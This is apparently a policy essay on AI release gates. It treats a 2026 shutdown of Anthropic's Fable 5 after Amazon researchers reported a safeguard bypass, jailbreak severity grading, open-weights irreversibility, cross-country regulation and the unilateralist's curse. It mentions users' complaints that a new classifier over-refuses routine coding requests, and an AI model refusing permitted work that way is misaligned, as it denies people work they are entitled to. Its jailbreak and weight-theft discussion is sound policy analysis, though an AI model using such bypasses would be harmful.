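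In its launch post for the model, Anthropic wrote that it probably could not prevent all universal jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone used them at scale. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to help find new attacks. Its decision to release the model therefore already relied on catching some problems afterwards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

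Both models came out on 9 June. Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had also told Anthropic, and that Jassy first mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies contacted officials. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells competing models, so it had an interest both in reporting the problem and in keeping it quiet.

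The two sides disagree about what happened next. A source close to Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. White House officials say they spent hours asking for cooperation. David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source close to Anthropic denies that Amodei refused.

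At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received an export-control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

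On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, and Mythos 5 returned to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, while Fable stayed unavailable. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because officials could vet each of its users. On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026; Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026) and to other companies' cloud services later.

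*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the conditions on the return. In a letter, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

### How well the gate worked

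The shutdown was fast, coming about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent and less than five hours after the directive. It was technically simple because Anthropic and its cloud partners ran every copy. Detection looks less dependable. The warning reached the government because an outside company had tested the model and its chief executive happened to have a call scheduled.

The weakest part was the government's legal authority for the directive. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence, and both uses were new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring such access under export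 control. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. If a court had suspended it, Fable could have returned whether or not it was dangerous.

The directive also fit the danger poorly. An American criminal could misuse a jailbroken model as easily as a foreign one, but the order covered only foreign nationals. It cut off everyone because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If developers build such controls, the same order would leave a dangerous model available to every American user. A law that let the government block a model for everyone would not have this gap.

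### A late catch or a false rejection

In the government's view, a late safety check caught a problem that earlier checks had missed. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more powerful version (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and considered the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today.

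In Anthropic's view, the government wrongly rejected a system that was no riskier than others on the market. The company tested older and weaker models on the same material, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. They found the same software flaws as Fable, and every model tested could match the one result that went beyond finding flaws. None of them was under export control. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the order. One of them, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, had read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her and considered it ordinary defensive work.

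These comparisons cover only what Amazon's researchers wrote down. MTS Live's *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* cites benchmarks on which Mythos Preview (the predecessor of Mythos 5) and a specialised OpenAI model clearly outperformed the other models, especially in long, multi-step attacks. If the bypass also worked for tasks like these, it doesn't matter much that weaker models could do the easy ones.

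To decide between the two readings, independent evaluators would have to reproduce the bypass, try variations of it, and apply them to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. If Fable completed such tasks, the late gate caught a real problem. If it completed only what other models already could, Anthropic's reading would have much stronger support. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends a standing government process of this sort. Officials would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, grade its severity and match the response to the grade. The grade would depend on how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, whether it survives long tasks, how dangerous the unlocked abilities are, and how many people could obtain the jailbreak.

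After Fable's return, Anthropic published its own draft severity scale for jailbreaks. The first criterion is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. If it adds nothing, it gets the lowest grade, whatever its other features. Anthropic's test results would put Amazon's finding in that grade. The scale is a reasonable way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but a weaker guide to whether a system should be on the market, because its baseline is what is already on the market. If GPT-5.5 were itself too dangerous to release, an equally dangerous Fable would be too, and stopping it would be a correct rejection, though stopping only one of several such models would achieve little.

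CAISI, as the American testing centre was then called, retested the model during the shutdown. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Their verdict on the original safeguards matters more here, because the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but that doesn't show whether the technique was ever dangerous. This verdict supports the view that the shutdown was a false rejection, especially since the centre belongs to the department that issued the order. But Anthropic is reporting a verdict on its own product, in one sentence and without figures, and even safeguards stronger than any others can be too weak for the model they are meant to control.

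It is also unclear what the government knew when it acted. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI. He also confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the order. If CAISI did assess Fable before 12 June, publishing that assessment alongside the retest would show whether its view had changed, and why.

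Officials may have had reasons other than the bypass. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. An administration official also said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. If so, officials were responding to a different danger, and a short stop could have made sense even if the bypass was trivial.

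On the bypass, a false rejection seems the more likely explanation. Officials have not published evidence against Anthropic's comparison, and outside specialists agree with it. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic or people it showed the research to, so this conclusion could change if CAISI published its results.

A false rejection can still be a sensible decision at the time. Suppose each day without the model harms society by 1 unit and a serious cyberattack would harm it by 1,000. An 18-day stop, about as long as the actual one, is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than 1.8 percentage points, while a two-day stop needs to lower it by only 0.2 points. Anthropic had already checked on 12 June that other public models could find the same flaws. A government laboratory could probably have repeated that comparison within days, so if the order was a mistake, most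 of the harm came from how long it lasted.

The repair's new classifier flags harmless requests more often, especially in routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users who complained that the model had become less useful than it was at launch.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

Switching off a hosted model does not take back what it has already told attackers. Competitors may also have copied some of its abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to do this through almost 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. A thief could also take the model itself. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) concedes that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt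 could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. After such a theft, Anthropic could still cut off its own customers but could not withdraw the stolen copy.

A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up the power to stop it after release. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machines and share copies, which an order to the developer cannot stop. Within a day of the Fable shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, a model with open weights, and its competitor Moonshot released another, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*. CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.2's abilities and safeguards. Its findings can help defenders prepare, but they can no longer stop the release.

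In the calculation, the chance that somebody can still switch the system off falls to zero. The withdrawal gate then catches nothing, so the 0.01 is no longer reduced to 0.004. To get back to 0.004, the checks before release would have to miss 60% fewer dangerous systems. C could do this alone by cutting its false-approval rate from 0.10 to 0.04. If it did so only by tightening its standard, its false-rejection rate would rise from 20% to about 35% in the bell-curve model, and the chain would let through 55% of safe systems instead of 68%.

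Reviewing an open-weights model would also be harder, because users can leave out its classifiers and reviewers would have to judge the model without them. Reviewers of Fable could count its classifiers as part of the system, but an open release would have let users remove them. That would have amounted to releasing Mythos to everyone, which Anthropic considered too dangerous.

A developer can also improve a hosted model after its release. Anthropic, for example, trained and installed a new classifier in under three weeks. If someone finds a new way to misuse an open model a year after its release, the developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Reviewers of an open model would therefore need to anticipate attacks that don't exist yet, using the tests available at release.

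Open weights do protect users from a mistaken withdrawal. Fable's customers lost the model overnight, including those who had built it into their products, but nobody could have taken GLM-5.2 away from a company running it on its own computers. In the invented example, publishing the weights of every released system would save about six safe ones from wrongful withdrawal and leave 0.6 dangerous ones in use. That trade-off is worthwhile for systems whose worst failures are minor, but not for a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The developer of such a model would do better to offer it as a hosted service first and publish the weights only after monitoring it long enough to find what the reviewers missed.

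## Several countries and several developers: when one permissive release reaches everyone

People in any country can download an open-weights model, even if their own regulator has rejected it. To see how much a strict regulator can still achieve, suppose gates A, B and C belong to three countries, and each country's approval lets a developer sell its system there.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
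|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dangerous system goes on sale at home | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance that it goes on sale in at least one of the three | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The second row is the figure for a developer that may choose among three independent reviewers.

The first row matters for harm that stays in the country where a company sells the system. Hiring software that ranks applicants unfairly hurts people who apply to the employers that use it, and a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice hurts its users. The second row matters for harm that crosses borders. A criminal in country A can use a hacking model against a hospital in country C, and a pathogen released in one country can spread to the other two.

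Country C can do little to reduce cross-border harm by improving its own gate. Even a perfect gate in C would only lower the chance of a release somewhere from 0.64 to 0.60. Halving A's false-approval rate would lower it to 0.46, so C would gain more by paying for better tests in A. C's gate also still rejects one safe system in five, which C's residents then go without.

The risk grows with the number of countries. If twenty countries each had a gate as strict as C's and their errors were independent, at least one of them would approve a dangerous system 88% of the time. The chance would be lower if the regulators looked at the same evidence, because they would make many of the same mistakes. If all their mistakes were the same, it would be 10%.

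### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is the best-known case of a strict regulator protecting its own public. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in 46 countries prescribed it to women who were pregnant or later became pregnant. Nobody had tested it on pregnant women. More than 10,000 babies had severe deformities, and thousands of pregnancies ended in miscarriage.

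In the United States, the application went to Frances Oldham Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, in September 1960. At the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey kept asking for better evidence of safety, and each incomplete answer restarted the 60-day period. The manufacturer was still waiting in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to birth defects.

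Kelsey's refusal did not keep the drug out completely. The American company had already given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug, which the law allowed without approval. The FDA counted 17 affected American children, and later research suggests there were more. But tablets sold in Germany could harm a pregnancy in the United States only if someone carried them there. If the harm had spread from person to person, the refusal would have protected Americans far less.

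### AI models that reached Europe late

A developer may keep a model out of a strict market without waiting for a regulator to reject it. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers recorded which releases came to the EU or the UK later than to the United States, or not at all, and searched public sources for the most likely reason.

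Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. Among models that led the field at the time, only Claude 3 Opus was delayed in the EU. Its web app arrived there 71 days late, but European software developers could use the model through its programming interface from the first day.

The dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases. The total seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

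Data protection law appears to be the main regulatory barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models. The UK has broadly similar privacy law but fewer delays, which GovAI attributes to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of the rules there. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. The act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026.

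*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) omits the word "tentatively" when reporting the 56 cases. The word matters because public sources mostly contain what companies choose to disclose. A company lobbying against a law has a reason to blame it for a delay, and one with an unfinished product may prefer to talk about regulation. Nobody can observe when the same model would have been released under different rules.

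The comparison also misses some effects of regulation. If a company changed a model worldwide to satisfy European law, or dropped it everywhere, the study would find no delay relative to the United States. The study also doesn't show whether the late models were dangerous, so it can't separate sensible caution from false rejections. John Lidiard, a co-author, told Markeviciute that policymakers should count delayed access as a drawback when they design rules for AI. That is fair, but they would also need to estimate the harm avoided.

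The delays gave Europeans almost no protection against cross-border dangers. A model released late in Paris was usually already on sale in New York, where a hacker could use it against a French company.

### Comply, evade or leave

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the contest between regulators and AI companies as a game with several moves. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, a company can comply or try to evade the rules. The government can then tolerate the evasion or step up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad, and the company can respond by leaving the market.

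A country can therefore end up with no regulation, compliance, partial evasion, or no product. The late European releases are mostly examples of having no product, and so is the decision by Google and Meta to leave China instead of complying with its censorship laws.

When many countries play this game at once, it again has four possible results. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, or they may agree on common rules. One powerful market may set the standard for everybody. Or the rules may diverge so much that companies have to build separate products or leave some countries. Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025), the journal article behind the model, describes the trade-off that influences which result countries reach. Loose coordination lets companies exploit the gaps between countries, while strict national rules split the market, so governments with similar interests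 may form clubs.

The model doesn't predict how often each result will occur, because it contains no measured costs. It helps mainly by showing which costs to look for.

#### Forces that favour the strict country

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through companies' own choices. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a global company that faces many sets of rules complies with the strictest and then lobbies other governments to adopt it too, by which time its spending on compliance has become a barrier to new competitors.

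An invented example shows when this works. Suppose the strict market brings a company 30 units of profit, following the strict rule everywhere would cost 10, and making a separate version for the strict market would cost 15. The company then sells the strict version everywhere, as Apple did when the EU required USB-C chargers. If a separate version costs only 4, the company makes one, and people elsewhere don't get the protection. If the strict market is worth only 3, the company leaves that market.

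A company can often offer separate versions of a hosted AI model at little cost, because it can switch a feature or a filter on for some countries and off for others. In the GovAI data, companies treat markets differently. Other safety measures are harder to vary by country. A company cannot protect a model's weights from thieves for European customers only, and a dangerous ability that it removes during training is gone for every user. Rules about training and security should therefore spread further than rules about what a chatbot may say.

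How widely a rule spreads is a poor guide to how good it is. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that the Brussels effect began as a description of how EU rules spread abroad and turned into a claim that those rules deserve to govern. The strictest country can also differ by danger. The EU has been strict about personal data, but that does not stop the release of a model that can design a pathogen.

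A strict country can also block a release worldwide if it has power over the developer. If every developer of dangerous systems were in country C, and sales everywhere required C's approval, the chance of a release anywhere would fall from 0.64 to at most 0.10. The United States came close to using this power in June, when an order about foreign users made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 for all its customers. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit Europe's access to frontier AI more than Europe's own regulation does.

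This power lasts only as long as customers have no other supplier. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the order drove customers towards open models from abroad. It describes Zhipu's release of GLM-5.2, and the Rio de Janeiro city government's release of an open model a day later, as responses to the order. The developers may well have timed and advertised the releases as responses, but large models take a long time to train, so both must have been nearly ready when the order was issued.

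#### Forces that favour the lenient country

A developer can sometimes move its staff or computers to a country with fewer rules. Users can also access systems in other countries by hiding their location or buying access from an intermediary. With open weights, one permissive release makes a model available in every country at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open models only several months behind the best closed ones.

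The gap has been even smaller for some dangers. In August 2025, OpenAI found that its open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

Governments may loosen their rules to attract investment or keep up with a rival. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it defeats its own purpose, because the lead a country gains does not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that drops its safety rules may gain a few months, but the added danger crosses borders and remains for everyone, including its own residents.

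Abiri also argues that good rules attract investment by reducing uncertainty. This argument is weaker, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, and a factory cannot serve foreign customers as easily as a hosted model can.

China requires a filing before a large model's public launch, so it is not simply lenient. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. But the filing gives little protection to people abroad, who can download a Chinese model's weights and run it with different instructions.

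Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation, with some cooperation among allies, and think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the near future. Their forecast fits most of what has happened since, including the order on Fable. But it may be too pessimistic about security and testing, where a developer spends mostly on one model that serves every market.

### How much relocation has happened

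United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) warns that AI developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move to a more permissive country, and compares them to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast. It gives no example of a developer that has moved.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, looked for ways to obey the letter of the EU's AI Act while defeating its purpose. A company might keep its system off the EU market, claim an exemption for research or open source, or add a token human reviewer so that the product no longer counts as autonomous. Because Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies doing any of this so far, they relied on older cases from other industries. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals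 to create similar plants that the rules did not cover.

Moving its headquarters would not help a company much, because the act applies to systems placed on the EU market and to systems whose output is used in the EU, wherever the company is based. To escape the act, the company would have to give up its European customers, which would cost far more than complying. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing a system into line costs up to €400,000 in some cases. Frontier models would cost more to assess, but still little compared with their European revenue.

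In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might have to leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer moving abroad to escape AI safety rules, but this is not very reassuring because the rules are so new. Looking for relocations would also miss start-ups that chose a lenient country from the beginning, and outsiders rarely learn why a company opened an office in one city rather than another.

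The visible response from companies has been to hold products back. For a strict country, this limits local harm better than relocation does, but a developer that withdraws is as dangerous as one that relocates when the harm crosses borders.

### Several developers with the same dangerous model

Developers are in much the same position as countries. Several may be able to build the same dangerous system, and a release by any one of them can affect everyone.

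In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members can each take a step that affects all the others. Every member wants only the common good and acts on their own judgement of whether the step is worth taking. Bostrom and colleagues show that the group will take the step more often than is best, and call this the unilateralist's curse.

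Suppose five developers have similar models, and releasing any of them would be harmful on balance, with a true value of −1. The developers don't know this. Each estimates the value with an independent error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases its model if the estimate is above zero. One developer on its own would make this mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five does is

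1 − 0.841⁵ = 0.58.

With ten developers it would be 82%. The decision falls to whoever has overestimated the benefits most, even though nobody in the example is reckless or greedy. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the related "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages members from acting alone, and consider three ways to apply it. In the example, each developer could require a higher estimate before releasing anything, to allow for the other four, or they could all follow the majority. The last column is for a beneficial model with a true value of +1.

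| Rule for the five developers | Harmful model released | Beneficial model withheld by all |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| Each needs an estimate above 0.8 | 17% | 1.3% |
| At least three must expect a benefit | 3% | 3% |

Setting a higher bar for release requires no communication between developers, but each one has to know roughly how many others are making the same decision. The majority rule is better at preventing harmful releases, but it needs an agreement that binds the developers who are optimistic about the release.

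One company's restraint achieves little by itself in this model. If one of the five never released a harmful system and the others did not change, the chance of a harmful release would fall only from 58% to 50%. If its example persuaded the other four to adopt the higher bar, the chance would fall to 14%.

#### Objections to the curse

A blog post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that society often benefits when people act without general consent. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone whose contemporaries disapproved. This is a good argument against requiring conformity in science or politics, where others can usually correct a mistake, but it carries less weight for a model that could cause a pandemic.

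If each of the five developers could instead veto a release by any of the others, a beneficial model would be released only 42% of the time. This is equivalent to the all-must-approve chain, which has a high rate of false rejections.

Two assumptions in the example probably do not hold for AI companies. The first is that developers make independent errors. They read the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so they will often be wrong together, which lowers the chance of a harmful release toward the 16% for a single developer. The second is that every developer wants the common good. Developers also earn money from a release and bear only part of the harm, so they are more willing to release, which raises the chance of a harmful one.

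### When one developer is ahead

The example also assumed that all five developers had equally capable models on the same day. But a careless company can't release a dangerous model until it has one. Suppose the leader could release such a model in January, a second company in April and a third in October. If only the leader refuses, the release is delayed by three months, and if the second company also refuses, the delay is nine months. At any time, then, the release depends on the weakest safety check among developers that already have the dangerous ability.

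Whether the extra months do any good depends on who has to wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares attackers with the means to find a substitute, for example by stealing a model or using a foreign one, with defenders such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. If each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, the chance that it has one by time *t* is

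1 − e^(−λ*t*).

With Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after a year. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it rather than withholding it would therefore add more to the defenders' expected abilities than to the attackers'.

This does not show that developers should release. Commey includes a third group, opportunistic attackers who would not bother to find a substitute, and an open release gives them nearly the full benefit at once. Each of the four policies Commey compares, from controlled access to minimally restricted open weights, comes out best for some parameter values. The rates are assumptions, so the model is useful mainly as a list of things to measure. To judge whether a rival's release makes caution pointless, a reviewer should ask how soon each group could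 get an adequate substitute for the particular dangerous ability.

Developers that are behind may also depend on the leader's work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models' answers, published research and methods that others have already shown to work. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might stay much the same.

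If that is right, the leader's gate delays the leader's own model and also slows the developers with weaker gates. The estimate depends on how much of China's progress comes from following, which outsiders can measure only roughly. It also matters what the American companies hold back, because a model they keep from the public but describe in a research paper still helps the developers who follow them.

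### Clauses about a rival's release

Some safety frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous system. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 permits this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

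Anthropic's policy of May 2025 went a little further, because it could apply before a rival had released anything. If another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that it would add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge that risk and to press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is vaguer, saying only that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

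The case for such clauses is that strictness loses customers and may no longer improve safety. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to attack a power grid, a second developer protects nobody by refusing to answer the same question. GovAI has nevertheless raised concerns about companies lowering their protections because of competitors' releases.

The clauses can raise the number of dangerous models on the market without changing the chance that at least one is released. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models and each independently releases its model with probability 0.10. The chance of at least one release is 27%, and the expected number of releases is 0.30. If each developer that had refused reconsiders after a first release, and half of them give in, the chance of at least one release is still 27%, but the expected number rises to 0.56.

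The extra models do little harm if the first one has open weights and is just as capable. They do more harm if the first is a hosted service its developer could have switched off, because an attacker who loses access can go to the next company. They also do more harm if the second company misjudges its rival and releases a more dangerous model. A developer under commercial pressure will find it easy to conclude that somebody else has already made the danger unavoidable.

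OpenAI's conditions address part of this problem. But OpenAI decides whether they are met, and no outside body has to agree that the rival's system is as dangerous as the one OpenAI is about to release. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to tighten its safeguards when a rival adopts stricter ones.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks did not depend on what rivals did. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if progress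 was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that competition can drive companies to lower their standards, but argues that a careful company can also lead others to raise theirs. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This effect lowered the chance from 58% to 14% in the example with five developers. The evidence for it is Amodei's own account of Anthropic's recruiting, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

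The six-week delay itself will probably change little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and says it is probably slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than the delay largely because Anthropic's other research continues while the next training run waits.

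Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities for 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. He estimates that if such a wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

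*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree well, but they come from one forecasting model and would share any mistake in it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short.

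Outsiders cannot check the delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins. It also notes that the company's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the delay is probably real, but it may not last as long as safety requires.

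Lifland and Amodei disagree most about other countries. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's estimate gives some support to a middle position, in which the United States could regulate its own developers without losing its lead. If Lifland is right about the timescale, however, America's lead of months is too short whether or not it regulates, and the release decision would eventually pass to whichever capable developer had the weakest safety check.

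## How to design a chain of gates without a single point of failure

The designer of a chain of gates has to find out which fault lets the most dangerous systems through before choosing a repair. A better test does little good if an executive ignores the result, and the same is true of a stronger veto when no gate tests for the danger.

### Repairing one chain

Take the three invented gates again, with false-approval rates of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. They fail together on 30% of dangerous systems, as in the earlier example of shared errors, so all three approve 3.7% of them. An executive also overrules 20% of the chain's rejections. The share of dangerous systems that reach the public is then

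0.037 + 0.963 × 0.20 = 0.23.

| Repair | Share of dangerous systems released |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| End the overrides | 0.037 |
| End the overrides and halve the rate of A, the weakest gate | 0.0335 |
| End the overrides and halve the overlap, from 30% to 15% | 0.0235 |
| End the overrides and halve the rate of C, the strictest gate | 0.0185 |

Ending the overrides matters most by far. If the executive kept the power to override, halving C's rate would lower the share only from 0.23 to about 0.21.

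Once the overrides are removed, improving C helps more than improving A, because A's rate has no effect when the gates fail together. Halving C's rate halves the overall figure. All four changes together reduce it to just under 0.01, about what the original gates would have achieved if their errors had been independent.

This ranking depends on the invented inputs. If the gates failed together on fewer than 10% of dangerous systems, halving A's rate would help more than halving the overlap. If each gate tested for a different danger, it would usually be best to improve the weakest gate first.

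The choice also depends on each change's drawbacks, including how many safe systems it stops. Suppose there are 100 dangerous candidates and 900 safe ones. If C halves its rate only by tightening its standard, the chain releases about two fewer dangerous systems but stops 94 more safe ones. Halving the overlap prevents slightly fewer dangerous releases than tightening C's standard, but stops only about 16 more safe systems if the gates also agree less often about those. Ending the overrides prevents 19 dangerous releases but stops 51 safe systems that the executive would have let through.

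### A remedy for each fault

#### Shopping for a reviewer

A register of submissions and rejections would let each reviewer see what earlier reviewers decided. European rules on medical devices already require manufacturers to disclose earlier refusals. Developers would have to register a system before its review begins, because otherwise they could withdraw it when the review goes badly and leave no record.

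Some evidence from medicine suggests that advance registration works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers did not have to register a trial in advance, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, only two did. Other things changed over the same period, but one would expect this drop if researchers could no longer choose which result to present as the main one.

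Near-copies complicate a register of AI models. A digital fingerprint of the weights shows whether two files are identical, but a few minutes of extra training changes the fingerprint. The developer would therefore have to declare which earlier version a model comes from and what has changed since.

A register alone also leaves developers free to start with the most lenient reviewer. In the invented example, where one approval is enough, banning second attempts lowers the false-approval rate only from 0.64 to 0.50 if every developer chooses A. Also assigning reviewers at random lowers it to 0.27.

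#### Gaps between tests

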